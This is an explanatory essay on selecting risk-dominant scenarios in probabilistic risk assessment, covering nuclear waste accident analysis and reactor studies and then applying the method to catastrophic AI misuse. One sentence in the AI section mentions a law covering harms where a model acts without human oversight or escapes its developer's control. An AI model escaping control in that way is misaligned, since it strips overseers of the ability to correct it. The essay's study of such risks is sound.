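# Selecting and Testing the Scenarios That Dominate Risk, and Applying the Method to Catastrophic AI Misuse

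## What makes a scenario risk-dominant?

Risk analysis is the study of what can go wrong with an activity, how often, and how much harm it would do. Its numerical branch, probabilistic risk assessment, developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries in the mid-twentieth century. A reactor or a waste store can fail in far more ways than anyone could study closely, so analysts list candidate scenarios, keep the few that account for most of the risk, and test whether the ranking holds when its assumptions change. More recently, researchers have tried to apply this method to the harm that people could deliberately cause with artificial intelligence.

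A scenario is a sequence of events from a starting event to a harm. For example, a pipe breaks, a backup pump fails to start, the core overheats, and radioactive gas escapes. A risk-dominant scenario is one that contributes a large share of total risk under a stated measure of risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists "dominant accident sequences" among the results a reactor assessment should yield. The measure has to be stated because different scenarios on the same list can dominate depending on how the analyst adds up the risk.

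### Risk as a set of triplets

Much of the vocabulary goes back to two American risk consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "What is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? An answer to all three is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is then the whole set of triplets:

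R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … , (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Without the likelihoods, we have only a list of hazards, or sources of danger. Kaplan and Garrick use the ocean as an example. It is the same hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great for someone in a rowboat and small for a passenger on a liner.

The damage *x* is the severity of the scenario. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) allows it to have separate components for people, property, the environment and reputation, and to vary over time. To identify scenarios and estimate their severity, an analyst also needs an inventory, which is a record of what could cause or suffer harm, with its amounts, properties and locations. For nuclear waste, the subject of the next section, the inventory lists where each container is and what it holds. If a container is missing from the inventory, the analyst will probably miss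 the scenarios that involve it.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish two meanings of likelihood, frequency and probability. Frequency is the rate at which an event would occur over many repetitions, such as events per year or per flight. Probability is a degree of belief, and they define its scale with a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Giving a horse a 0.632 probability of winning means being as confident in that outcome as in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. Nobody has a count for a catastrophe that has never happened, but an analyst can imagine the count and state how strongly the evidence supports each possible frequency. In the fuller version of their definition of risk, this probability distribution over frequencies replaces the single *p* in each triplet.

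People often define risk more simply as probability times consequence, which analysts call the expected loss. According to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, it is measured in damage per unit of time, such as euros per year, and the total for a list of scenarios is the sum of their expected losses. Kaplan and Garrick thought this definition misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever the two products match. They preferred to speak of probability *and* consequence.

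Their alternative to the single number is the risk curve. The analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up their likelihoods, starting with the most severe. The running total at each step is the likelihood of damage at that level or higher. This total is an exceedance probability if the likelihoods are probabilities for a stated period, and a frequency of exceedance if they are frequencies. The two are nearly equal at small values. For example, an event that occurs at random with a frequency of 0.1 per year has a probability of about 0.095 of occurring at least once in a given year. When the frequencies are uncertain, the analyst draws a family of curves instead of one. These curves show, for example, the frequency that the true value has a 90 per cent chance of not exceeding.

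A list of triplets can leave out scenarios nobody has thought of, a problem analysts now call completeness uncertainty. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment from 1975, had objected that the real list is infinite, so any finite analysis is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the same gap affects every alternative to building reactors, and they proposed adding an "other" entry to the list for everything not yet imagined. No such scenario has happened so far, and analysts can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to estimate the frequency of "other" from that record.

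A clean record is valid but limited evidence that an unimagined event is rare. If the event strikes at random with a constant frequency, 1,000 years without one makes frequencies above about three per thousand years implausible. That record provides almost no evidence about whether the frequency is once in ten thousand years or once in a million, and none about how bad the event would be.

### Event trees and fault trees

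To find the scenarios for the triplets, Kaplan recommends starting with a clear description of the operation going as planned. Every risk scenario departs from that plan at an initiating event and continues to an end state. One initiating event can lead to many scenarios, depending on what works and what fails afterwards. The analyst maps these in an event tree, working forwards from cause to outcome. In a fault tree, the analyst starts with an unwanted outcome and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it.

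The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* illustrates both with a parachute jump. In words, and assuming that either the rip cord or the automatic device is enough to open the reserve chute, the trees look like this:

```
EVENT TREE (forwards from the jump)

Jump from aircraft
  |- main chute opens ............... lands safely
  |- main chute fails
       |- reserve chute opens ....... lands safely
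       |- reserve chute fails ....... dies

FAULT TREE (backwards from the failure)

Reserve chute fails, because
  |- chute tangles, OR
  |- chute does not deploy, because
       |- rip cord breaks, AND
       |- automatic device fails
```

The fault tree gives the probability that the reserve chute fails, which the event tree needs. In an example with invented figures, the rip cord breaks in 5 per cent of attempts and the automatic device fails in 10 per cent, so both fail together in 0.5 per cent. The reserve chute tangles in another 0.5 per cent, so it fails about 1 time in 100. If the main chute fails once in 1,000 jumps, the path to a death has a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000 per jump. A club that makes 20,000 jumps a year would expect 0.2 deaths a year from this scenario.

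Multiplying the probabilities is only correct if the failures are independent. If one careless packer folds both chutes, a failed main chute suggests that the reserve is bad too, so the probability that both fail is higher than the product. The fault tree also shows that a tangle can disable the reserve chute by itself, while a broken cord does so only if the device also fails. Analysts call a set of failures a minimal cut set if together they are enough to cause the outcome and every one of them is needed. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), the Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree together. The study showed that analysts could estimate the chance of a reactor disaster by breaking it into events small enough to observe.

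### Five invented scenarios

Suppose an analyst has finished the trees, has five scenarios left, and measures severity only in deaths. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Scenario | Events per year | Deaths per event | Expected deaths per year | Yearly frequency of an event at least this deadly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.111101 |
| B | 0.01 | 200 | 2 | 0.011101 |
| C | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.001101 |
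| D | 0.0001 | 50,000 | 5 | 0.000101 |
| E | 0.000001 | 10 million | 10 | 0.000001 |

Scenario A dominates by frequency, making up 90 per cent of the events the analyst expects. It contributes only 0.5 of the 27.5 expected deaths a year, while C and E contribute the most, at 10 each. If only events with more than a million deaths count, E accounts for all of the risk.

The tie between C and E illustrates what Kaplan and Garrick disliked about the single number. Over fifty years each contributes 500 expected deaths, but C has about a 5 per cent chance of happening in that time, while E has a chance of one in 20,000. In nearly every possible fifty-year history E kills nobody, and its entire contribution to the average comes from the very few in which it kills ten million people.

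Weighting the deaths can break the tie, and Kaplan and Garrick let the analyst do this with a utility function, a scale of how bad each level of damage is. Raising the deaths in each event to the power 1.2 makes one disaster with a thousand deaths count as worse than a thousand single deaths, and E then outweighs C by about four to one. With a power of 0.8, E falls to fourth place, behind C, B and D. The right exponent can't be determined from the triplets. Kaplan and Garrick treat risk analysis as an input to a decision, in which costs and benefits matter as well, so the measure has to be chosen to fit the decision. A hospital planning its emergency beds has good reason to look at A and B, while a government asking whether its country could survive the worst would look at E. A ranking can mislead readers if it is reported without the measure that produced it.

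Dominance in this sense also differs from being the worst case. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* defines a worst-case scenario as the one with the highest physically possible consequence, however unlikely, and a worst *credible* scenario as the most severe plausible one. E is the worst case on this list under any measure, but it dominates under only some measures.

The ranking also depends on how finely the analyst divides the list of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick point out that entries such as "pipe break" are really categories, covering breaks of many kinds and sizes. If the analyst split C into ten variants with a frequency of 0.0001 each, every variant would carry one expected death a year and none would rank above B, even though the total risk would be unchanged. Comparisons of share therefore mean little unless the scenarios are about equally broad and don't overlap, so that no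 event is counted twice.

The other is error in the inputs. Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's assumptions to see how its results change. If the true frequency of E were three times in ten million years instead of once in a million, its expected deaths would fall from 10 a year to 3, and it would rank below D. No record of observations could be long enough to tell these two frequencies apart. The ranking of C above A by expected deaths is much less sensitive to error, since C would have to be twenty times rarer for the two to be equal.

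### Catastrophic misuse of AI

The triplet definition of risk needs little change to apply to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines AI risk as the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse, combined with the severity of their outcomes. Touzet and colleagues criticize published estimates for mostly stopping at measuring what a model can do. A capability is a source of risk, which Kaplan and Garrick call a hazard, and a test score is not measured in deaths per year. Estimating the risk from a capability requires specifying who would use the system, against what target, and which steps would have to succeed.

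A misuse pathway is a scenario in which a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. It can begin with an attacker's decision to try, much as an accident scenario might begin with a broken pipe, and its branches are the steps at which the attempt succeeds or fails. Kaplan suggested that analysts of ordinary accidents could find more scenarios by asking themselves, "If I wanted to make something go wrong, how could I do it?" Those analysts only had to imagine causing harm, but an attacker intends to cause it. Unlike a failing pipe, an attacker can also choose another branch when the first one is blocked.

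Definitions of catastrophic misuse vary widely. Jackson and colleagues define it by the kind of attack, including AI-enabled threats in the cyber domain and those involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, instead sets a threshold for the size of the harm, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law also covers some harms that are not misuse, in which a model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's control.

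Other work reserves the word "catastrophe" for far greater destruction. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković leave the exact boundary of a global catastrophe vague, but they include an event that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses and exclude one that causes 10,000 deaths. Some studies count only deaths.

On the invented list, SB 53's threshold excludes only A, and B accounts for 90 per cent of the remaining events by frequency. Bostrom and Ćirković's examples exclude A, B and C and don't settle whether D counts. The only clear case is E, which is ten thousand times rarer than B. The type of harm counted matters as much as the size of the threshold. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property and killed nobody would be catastrophic under SB 53, but a study that counts only mass death would omit it.

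## How did the US nuclear waste programme choose its dominant accidents?

In the mid-1990s the US Department of Energy was deciding where to treat and store the radioactive waste at its sites, much of which came from making nuclear weapons. It could leave the waste where it was, or move it to several regional sites or to one or a few central ones. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required the department to first prepare an environmental impact statement covering the accidents that might happen under each plan. Argonne National Laboratory led the accident analysis. *Radiological Accidents Potentially Important to Human Health Risk* (Mueller, Roglans-Ribas et al., 1995) summarized the analysis for a conference that winter, and *Analysis of Accident Sequences and Source Terms* (Mueller, Nabelssi et al., 1995) gave the full account in April.

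The U.S. Department of Energy's NEPA office issued guidance in 1993 on choosing accidents for environmental impact statements. Analysts were to consider the full range, from rare events with potentially severe consequences, such as earthquakes, to frequent events with very mild ones, such as routine industrial accidents. They were to spend the most effort on the scenarios that dominate risk, which is called a graded approach, and to judge dominance by likelihood and severity together. The department's *Recommendations for Analyzing Accidents under NEPA* (2002) later clarified and supplemented this guidance.

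The spectrum was very wide, because the statement covered four kinds of radioactive waste as well as chemical waste. Low-level waste consisted of several million cubic metres of contaminated equipment, sludge and concrete. Low-level mixed waste also contains hazardous chemicals, and about 50 sites held 180,000 cubic metres of it. Transuranic waste contains elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium. High-level waste is highly radioactive, gives off heat and comes mainly from reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. Most of it sat in underground tanks.

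Each kind of waste could go through several treatments at many sites, so the team narrowed the possibilities in three steps. It chose the operations and facilities most likely to matter, worked out the accident sequences that could occur there, and calculated each accident's source term, which is the amount and form of hazardous material released. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee then estimated the health effects.

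### Three classes of accident

The team chose the operations and facilities by looking at how much radioactive material each one held, what kind it was, how easily it could become airborne, how well the building would contain it, and how many people worked nearby. It considered only releases to the air, because earlier safety studies had found that these caused most of the harm. It ranked the sites by the radioactivity of each waste type and dropped those that held too little to justify a separate calculation. Three classes of accident remained: handling, storage and treatment.

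A handling accident breaks open a package of waste, for example when a worker drops a drum or hits one with a forklift. These accidents release little material, but they are fairly frequent and the worker is often right beside the package. The team therefore expected them to dominate the risk to workers but to pose little hazard to the public.

Mueller and colleagues expected that, at many locations, severe storage accidents would dominate the risk from releases to the public and to staff elsewhere on the site. A storage accident can involve thousands of packages at once, and many of the stores were outdoor pads or sheds with little or no containment. The team concentrated on fires that could spread through a whole store.

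Treatment often concentrates the waste and puts it close to heat, pressure or fuel. After comparing the treatment processes, the team picked incineration as the most likely to dominate the risk. Burning can shrink waste about a hundredfold, which concentrates the radioactive metals by about the same factor in ash that disperses easily.

For accidents that begin inside a facility, the team took frequencies from existing safety reports on similar facilities, usually from the high end of the published range. The reports on aircraft crashes and earthquakes were sparse and often out of date, so the team built event trees for those. It generally ignored accident sequences expected less than once in a million years, except where the consequences were very large or the frequency was very uncertain.

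The team then ranked the sequences at each site by frequency multiplied by radiation dose, using the dose to the most exposed member of the public at the site boundary. This product is an expected loss, the single-number measure of risk that Kaplan and Garrick distrusted. The team partly met their objection by selecting sequences from each of four frequency bands, so that rare, severe accidents were not ranked against common, mild ones. A broken drum would seldom rank high by dose at the boundary, but it stayed in the study because handling accidents had their own class, which in effect ranked the risks to workers separately.

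### What the team left out

The team excluded evaporating waste, mixing it into cement, compacting it, shredding it, and separating out mercury, because these operations lacked the energy to throw much material into the air. It also excluded most storage of waste that treatment had already turned into glass or another stable solid, since only extremely severe and improbable conditions would make such material airborne. Both exclusions are based on physics and look sound for releases to the air.

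The case for excluding tanks of liquid waste, other than high-level waste, was weaker. At the conference, Mueller and colleagues argued that the tanks had a low relative risk because drums, boxes and crates held more waste and were handled more. That suggests the tanks contribute less to total risk, but it does not show that the failure of one tank would be mild. The full report adds that severe tank accidents should be very infrequent and have limited consequences, except possibly for high-level waste.

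The team dropped many other accidents because a worse one "enveloped" them, meaning it was at least as severe in the respects that matter. An estimate for the worse accident was then also an upper limit for the milder one. The team used a broken drum to cover puncture wounds and torn gloves, and earthquakes to cover floods, most volcanic activity and high winds. Earthquakes covered even tornadoes because strong wind dilutes the radioactive cloud, and the team assumed still air for earthquakes.

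Unpublished work on drums stored outdoors at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, however, had found that flying debris in a storm could do more damage than an earthquake. The team therefore raised the damage it assigned to earthquakes until it covered the debris as well. This keeps the estimate cautious but makes the result harder to use. A manager who reads that earthquakes dominate might strengthen the racks, when preventing part of the calculated damage would require a wall to stop debris.

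Enveloping can also understate the total risk, because risk depends on frequency as well as severity. Suppose, for illustration, that two kinds of accident each destroy a store once in 10,000 years. A study that analyses only the worse kind, at its own frequency, misses half of the destroyed stores. To avoid this, an analyst has to raise the frequency of the remaining accident to cover the ones it replaces. Mueller and colleagues tried to cover each class of accident by setting the product of frequency and severity high enough.

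The team left out storage fires involving untreated low-level, mixed and transuranic waste for a different reason. The conference paper describes a method for analysing these fires, but by April the team had decided not to calculate them for the impact statement. The statement assumed that every site's stock of waste would grow, or at least not shrink, for about ten years before treatment began. The worst storage fire would therefore be equally bad under every plan, and calculating it would not help the department choose between them. This is a good reason to leave an accident out of a comparison, however dangerous the accident is. But it means the calculated results omit a class of accident that the team had expected to dominate public risk at many sites.

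The largest omission concerned high-level waste. The department had ruled the existing underground tanks outside the scope of the statement, so the team left out tank ruptures, fires and explosions, even though Mueller and colleagues thought these accidents "probably dominate the health risk" of managing high-level waste. Of the six phases in handling this waste, from the tanks to final burial, the statement covered only the temporary storage of waste already sealed in glass. The dominant accident in that phase was a canister breaking during handling. This result is correct for temporary storage, but it would badly mislead anyone who applied it to high-level waste as a whole.

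Ruling out the tanks also made other exclusions easier to defend. The team acknowledged that only large volumes of liquid high-level waste posed a reasonable threat of immediate and appreciable harm by routes other than the air. With the tanks already out of scope, it dropped those routes. It gave the absence of liquid high-level waste as a further reason for not analysing floods. If the department had put the tanks back into the study, the team would have had to reconsider both decisions.

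### Calculating the release

For radioactive material, the team calculated the source term by multiplying four factors:

```
source term = material at risk
              × damage fraction
              × respirable airborne release fraction
              × leak path factor
```

The material at risk is everything the accident could affect, such as the contents of one drum or a whole store. The damage fraction is the share of that material the accident exposes to forces that could make it airborne. The respirable airborne release fraction is the share of the exposed material that becomes airborne in particles small enough to breathe in, which the team took as below 10 micrometres across. The leak path factor is the share of these particles that gets past walls and filters to the outside air, and is 1 if nothing holds them back.

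The table below applies the formula to a store of 10,000 drums of solid, combustible waste. The radioactivity (in curies), the airborne release fractions and the single drum's leak path factor are invented. The other factors and the frequencies follow the team's assumptions.

| | One drum breaks open | Fire spreads through the store |
|---|---|---|
| Material at risk | 0.5 curies | 5,000 curies |
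| Damage fraction | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Respirable airborne release fraction | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Leak path factor | 1 | 1 |
| Source term | 0.0000125 curies | 0.5 curies |
| Events per year | 2 | 0.0001 |
| Expected release per year | 0.000025 curies | 0.00005 curies |

The fire releases 40,000 times as much as the broken drum, but drums break 20,000 times as often, so the fire's expected release is only twice as large. Expected release is also a poor guide to who gets hurt, because the drum releases its material beside a worker, while the fire sends most of its material up and away from the store. The team therefore needed the dose to particular people, as well as the curies released, to decide which accident dominated.

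The two breaches a year come from a simple handling formula. The team estimated one serious breach for every 10,000 handling operations, where an operation means picking up a drum, moving it and setting it down. Each drum goes through two operations, one when it arrives and one when it leaves. If the whole stock turns over once a year, the expected number of breaches is:

```
breaches per year = 0.0002 × number of drums
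                  = 0.0002 × 10,000
                  = 2
```

The estimate of one in 10,000 has reasonable support. Mueller and colleagues compared several earlier studies, whose rates ranged from 0.4 breaches per 10,000 operations at Los Alamos to 10 in an analysis that also counted very minor spills. Records of actual events at Savannah River showed 0.5 drops and 0.3 punctures per 10,000 forklift operations. The assumption that the drums are replaced every year is more questionable, and the team called it conservative. If the drums stayed for ten years on average, the same store would have one breach every five years instead of two a year.

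The frequency of the storage fire also comes from multiplying two numbers. The team assumed that a fire starts in a store once in a hundred years and that the system for putting it out fails one time in a hundred, which gives one fully developed fire in 10,000 years. That failure rate is typical of automatic systems such as sprinklers. At Savannah River, attempts to put out fires by hand failed 10 to 50 per cent of the time. In a store that relied on its staff alone, fully developed fires would therefore be 10 to 50 times as frequent, and the fire in the table would dominate the expected release by a wide margin.

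For canisters of high-level waste in glass, the team assumed one serious breach per 100,000 canisters handled, with the canister's entire contents exposed. It expected the building's filters to keep partly working, so it set the leak path factor at 0.001. These canisters can survive a fall of nine metres, and the team thought a breach would probably require something like a crane or a concrete cover falling on one.

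### Fires, plutonium and the missing inventories

Fires caused the most significant releases of radioactive material, in both storage and treatment, because they spread it easily through the air. Fires that began inside a facility were more frequent than those started by an aircraft crash or an earthquake, but crashes and earthquakes damaged a larger share of the material. In the representative incinerator fire, the flames destroy the seals around the filters, so ash escapes into the atmosphere. A kiln explosion would affect about four times as much ash, and the team thought it fifteen times as likely, but fires probably still mattered more because their ash bypassed the filters.

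The team also compared similar accidents involving similar quantities of each waste. Transuranic waste generally released the most curies, followed by low-level mixed waste and then low-level waste. The difference in harm between transuranic waste and the other two is probably greater than the difference in curies, because the team expected its heavy metals to cause considerably more significant exposures.

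These comparisons needed an inventory, but the department's database described the waste at each site and not in each building. For its storage calculations, the team therefore used a unit inventory, a standard quantity of waste with the average composition for that waste type at that site. An analyst can calculate the release from one unit and scale it up to a store of any size.

An average that is correct for a whole site can be wrong for every building on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 9,000 of the 10,000 drums hold 0.1 curies each and the other 1,000 hold 4.1. The average is 0.5 curies, as in the table. If the 1,000 stronger drums are all in one shed, that shed holds 4,100 curies, but a calculation using the unit inventory would put it at 500. The calculated release from a fire there would be about eight times too small, while the figures for the other sheds would be five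 times too large. The unit inventory can still be used to compare national plans, but not to identify the most dangerous shed.

Even the site records were unreliable. Mueller and colleagues wrote that estimates of the radioactivity in the existing waste were probably wrong by factors of between 2 and 100, depending on the waste's type, origin and current condition. At the conference, they had said that not knowing the exact physical and chemical composition of the inventories was one of the biggest sources of uncertainty in the results, because composition affects all four factors in the formula.

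One mislabelled drum can affect several terms in the calculation. Suppose the record says that a drum holds 0.5 curies of solid waste when it really holds 5 curies of liquid. The material at risk is then ten times higher than recorded. The damage fraction is four times higher, because the team assumed that a broken drum spills a quarter of a solid but all of a liquid. Together, these errors make the release 40 times larger than calculated, before any change in how much becomes airborne. If the real contents also burn hotter than expected and destroy the filters, the leak path factor could rise from 0.001 to 1. A drum's composition can also determine whether an accident happens at all, as it did in 2014 when a drum burst in an underground waste repository in New Mexico.

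Other inputs were no more certain. The team estimated that the frequency of the rarest accidents was uncertain by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and the source terms by several orders of magnitude. It was more confident in comparisons between plans because it had applied the same models and assumptions throughout. For example, if a model makes every release ten times too large, the ratio between two plans stays the same.

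That argument works for errors in the shared models, but much less well for errors in the inventory. If one site has understated its plutonium tenfold and another has recorded its own correctly, any comparison between them will contain the error. *A structured methodology for waste management facility accident analysis*, a later journal article on the method, describes the method as applicable to safety analyses in general. But the argument doesn't help an analyst decide whether a single building is safe enough, because that decision depends on the absolute risk. The analyst would first have to find out what the drums contain.

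## How do reactor studies reduce thousands of accident sequences to a few?

The waste team narrowed its list by judging which operations could release the most material. A reactor has so many backup systems that analysts instead generate the list with event trees and fault trees. Each path through an event tree is an accident sequence, and there are far too many to study individually.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) covered thousands of sequences that could melt a reactor core. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it, and his team modelled two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* (2012), the team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, though a 1978 review found that the study had greatly understated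 its uncertainties. Rasmussen's team and its successors made such lists manageable by reducing each sequence to its essential failures, discarding the rarest combinations and grouping the rest by the damage they do.

### Minimal cut sets

In the parachute example, the broken rip cord and the failed automatic device formed a minimal cut set, with neither failure enough by itself. Such sets are harder to spot when systems share parts. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, A and B, and either one is enough. Both pumps draw on the same power supply, P, and send their water through the same valve, V. If each letter stands for the failure of that part, the fault tree reduces as follows:

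```
cooling fails = V or [(A or P) and (B or P)]
              = V or P or (A and B)
```

The second line is shorter because a power failure stops both pumps by itself, so a combination such as "A and P" includes an unnecessary failure and can be removed. Three minimal cut sets remain: the valve alone, the power supply alone, and the two pumps together.

In an invented example, each pump fails 1 per cent of the time, the power supply 0.1 per cent and the valve 0.01 per cent. If these failures are independent, the cut sets have probabilities of 0.0001 for the valve, 0.001 for the power supply and 0.0001 for both pumps together. Their sum, 0.0012, very slightly overestimates the chance that cooling fails, because it double-counts the rare cases in which two cut sets occur at once. If the plant needs this cooling once every ten years, the cooling will fail when needed about 0.00012 times a year.

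The power supply accounts for 83 per cent of that frequency. An analyst who assumed that each pump had its own supply would get a failure probability of about 0.0002, less than a fifth of the correct figure. Real reactors also rely on shared power supplies. The NRC notes that station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power, commonly ranks high in risk studies because it disables the systems that cool the reactor and those that protect the containment, the strong building around it.

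The number of cut sets grows quickly. If core damage requires three separate systems to fail, and each can fail in 20 ways, there are 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, combinations, most of which contribute almost nothing to the risk of core damage.

### Cutoffs and convergence

To save time, analysts discard sequences whose frequency falls below a cutoff. Each discarded sequence may be negligible, but together they may add up to a significant share of the risk. For example, if the cutoff is one in a billion a year and the retained sequences sum to 20 in a million a year, another 10,000 sequences at half the cutoff frequency would add 5 in a million. The calculation would then miss 20 per cent of the true total of 25 in a million.

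Analysts usually check the cutoff by lowering it and recalculating until the total settles, which they call convergence. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish a joint standard for reactor risk assessments, and *ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard* (2024) announced a new edition. In an example from the 2009 edition, an analyst may stop when each tenfold reduction in the cutoff changes the total by less than the one before and the last change is under 5 per cent.

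The table extends the invented example to other cutoffs.

| Cutoff per year | Total frequency retained, per million years | Increase on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 17 | |
| 1 in 100 million | 19.5 | 15% |
| 1 in a billion | 20 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 25 | 25% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 25 | 0% |

This calculation passes the test at a cutoff of one in a billion, where the last step added only 2.6 per cent, after a step that added 15. But the next step would have added 25 per cent, because the 10,000 missing sequences all have frequencies just below that cutoff. Such a cluster is less likely in real models, which usually spread their sequences over a wide range of frequencies, but going a step or two further than the test requires takes little effort and helps guard against it. If the software counts the sequences it discards, the analyst can also calculate an upper limit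 on their combined frequency. Here, 10,000 sequences each below one in a billion cannot add up to more than 10 in a million.

### The 95 per cent and 1 per cent test

Even after the cutoff, too many sequences remain for close study. The 2009 standard defines significant sequences by their contribution to core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's fuel. A sequence is significant if it contributes more than 1 per cent of that frequency by itself, or if it is among those that together make up 95 per cent when the analyst adds sequences from most to least frequent. The analyst applies this test separately to each type of hazard, such as fires or earthquakes.

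Each condition keeps sequences that the other would drop. If one sequence accounts for 96 per cent of the frequency and another for 2 per cent, only the 1 per cent condition keeps the second. If 2,000 sequences contribute equally, each accounts for just 0.05 per cent, but the 95 per cent condition keeps 1,900 of them, which is safe but hardly shortens the list.

Neither condition depends on how bad the damage would be, so some sequences that fail the test could have very large releases. Partly for this reason, the standard also covers the frequency of large early releases, which reach the public before people can take effective protective action.

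### Why the division of scenarios matters

Suppose a certain pipe rupture would damage the core once in a million years. If an analyst models it as 2,000 equally likely break points, each has a frequency of one in two billion a year. A cutoff of one in a billion then removes them all, and the scenario disappears from the results although nothing at the plant has changed. Lowering the cutoff to one in ten billion brings it back, but splitting the rupture into 20,000 variants would remove it again.

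The 1 per cent condition has the same weakness, since a scenario with 5 per cent of the frequency no longer meets it if someone splits the scenario into ten equal parts of 0.5 per cent each. The 2009 standard reduces the problem by defining sequences by the safety functions or systems that fail, so 2,000 break points that disable the same systems belong to one sequence.

The general solution is to add up the variants that lead to the same result before comparing their total with any threshold. This works only if the variants survive the first calculation, so the cutoff must be well below the threshold. The analyst also has to decide which results count as the same. Rasmussen's team grouped accidents by the size, timing and other features of the release, using nine categories for Surry and five for Peach Bottom. *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), a 1990 NRC study of five plants, added an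 earlier step that grouped sequences into plant damage states. Sequences in the same state leave the reactor and its safety systems in a similar condition when core damage begins, for example with the reactor at high pressure and the containment sprays out of action. One analysis of what happens next can therefore cover all of them.

NUREG-1150 used broader categories to summarize core damage at each plant. The table gives its figures for the two plants from the 1975 study, in accidents per million reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

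| Type of accident | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Station blackout | 27 | 2.2 |
| Disturbance after which the reactor fails to shut down | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Other disturbances to normal operation | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Steam generator leak, or leak into a connected low-pressure system | 3.4 | none listed |
| Other loss of coolant | 6.0 | 0.26 |
| **Total from causes inside the plant** | **40** | **4.5** |
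| Fires and earthquakes | 26 | 23 |

Station blackout accounts for two-thirds of the core damage frequency from internal causes at Surry and about half at Peach Bottom. However, fires and earthquakes at Peach Bottom contribute five times as much as all internal causes combined, so a study of internal causes alone would have left out most of the plant's core damage frequency.

The fourth row shows the limits of ranking by frequency. Both types of leak can carry radioactive material past the containment, which is called containment bypass. They account for less than a tenth of Surry's internal total, but NUREG-1150 lists them, with station blackout, among the main contributors to the risk of death.

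Categories can also be too broad. A broad enough category will pass any threshold, and its single representative accident may then stand for others that are much milder or much worse. The NRC acknowledges that the categories in the table are a convenience and that other divisions are possible.

### How SOARCA chose its scenarios

The State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) reexamined Surry and Peach Bottom with newer computer models to give a realistic account of a few important accidents. Ideally, the SOARCA team would have chosen these accidents with a Level 3 assessment, which follows accidents through to public harm, but no current one covered both internal and external causes. Most existing studies were Level 1, which stops at core damage, so the team used core damage frequency as a substitute for risk.

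For accidents that began inside the plant, the team first discarded sequences with a frequency below one in 100 million per year. This removed 4 per cent of the core damage frequency at Peach Bottom and 7 per cent at Surry. The team then grouped the remaining sequences by how quickly they would damage the core and which equipment would still work, and compared each group's frequency with a threshold. The main threshold was one in a million per reactor-year. It was one in ten million for accidents that bypass the containment or make it fail early, because these could have much greater consequences, according to the NRC's *SOARCA Process, Step 1*.

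Comparing groups with the threshold largely solves the problem of the 2,000 variants, but the first discard came before the grouping, so a finely divided scenario could still have been lost at that step. The loss was a small share of the total, but not necessarily small compared with the thresholds. If Surry's total had been the 40 in a million from NUREG-1150, 7 per cent would be 2.8 in a million, which is large enough to count as a separate scenario.

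Good models of external causes were scarce, so the team used expert judgement to estimate the frequencies of earthquakes, fires and floods. It analysed every station blackout as if an earthquake had caused it, because an earthquake disables equipment at once and is more likely than other causes to break water tanks.

The team selected station blackouts at both plants and bypass accidents at Surry. In a long-term blackout, batteries keep some cooling running for several hours, while in a short-term blackout this cooling fails almost immediately. The team assumed that one in four short-term blackouts at Surry would also burst a steam generator tube. It made these a separate scenario, which qualified under the lower threshold at about 0.4 in a million.

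Large pipe breaks inside the containment, the accidents that reactor designers had traditionally planned for, had a frequency of only 7 in 10 billion at Surry. Rasmussen's team had already found that small leaks and ordinary disturbances were more likely to melt the core.

A bypass accident at Surry shows how much it can matter how a scenario is divided. Valves separate the high-pressure reactor from a low-pressure pipe that runs outside the containment. If the valves fail, the pipe can burst and coolant escapes outside. The NRC calculated a frequency of 3 in 100 million for this accident with its model, but thought the plant's owner had calculated 7 in 10 million, which was above the threshold for bypass. During visits in 2011, NRC staff learned that the higher figure was for a milder variant, in which one valve fails completely and the other only leaks. The owner's estimate for both valves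 failing completely was also about 3 in 100 million.

The two variants would easily have passed the threshold as a single scenario, but the worse one, the larger leak, fell below it when they were separated. Keeping them together would have misleadingly made the larger leak look about 24 times as frequent as it was. The team analysed the larger leak anyway, because earlier studies had often found it important. It also kept the short-term blackout at Peach Bottom, which had a frequency of 0.3 in a million, because the release would start after about 8 hours instead of 20.

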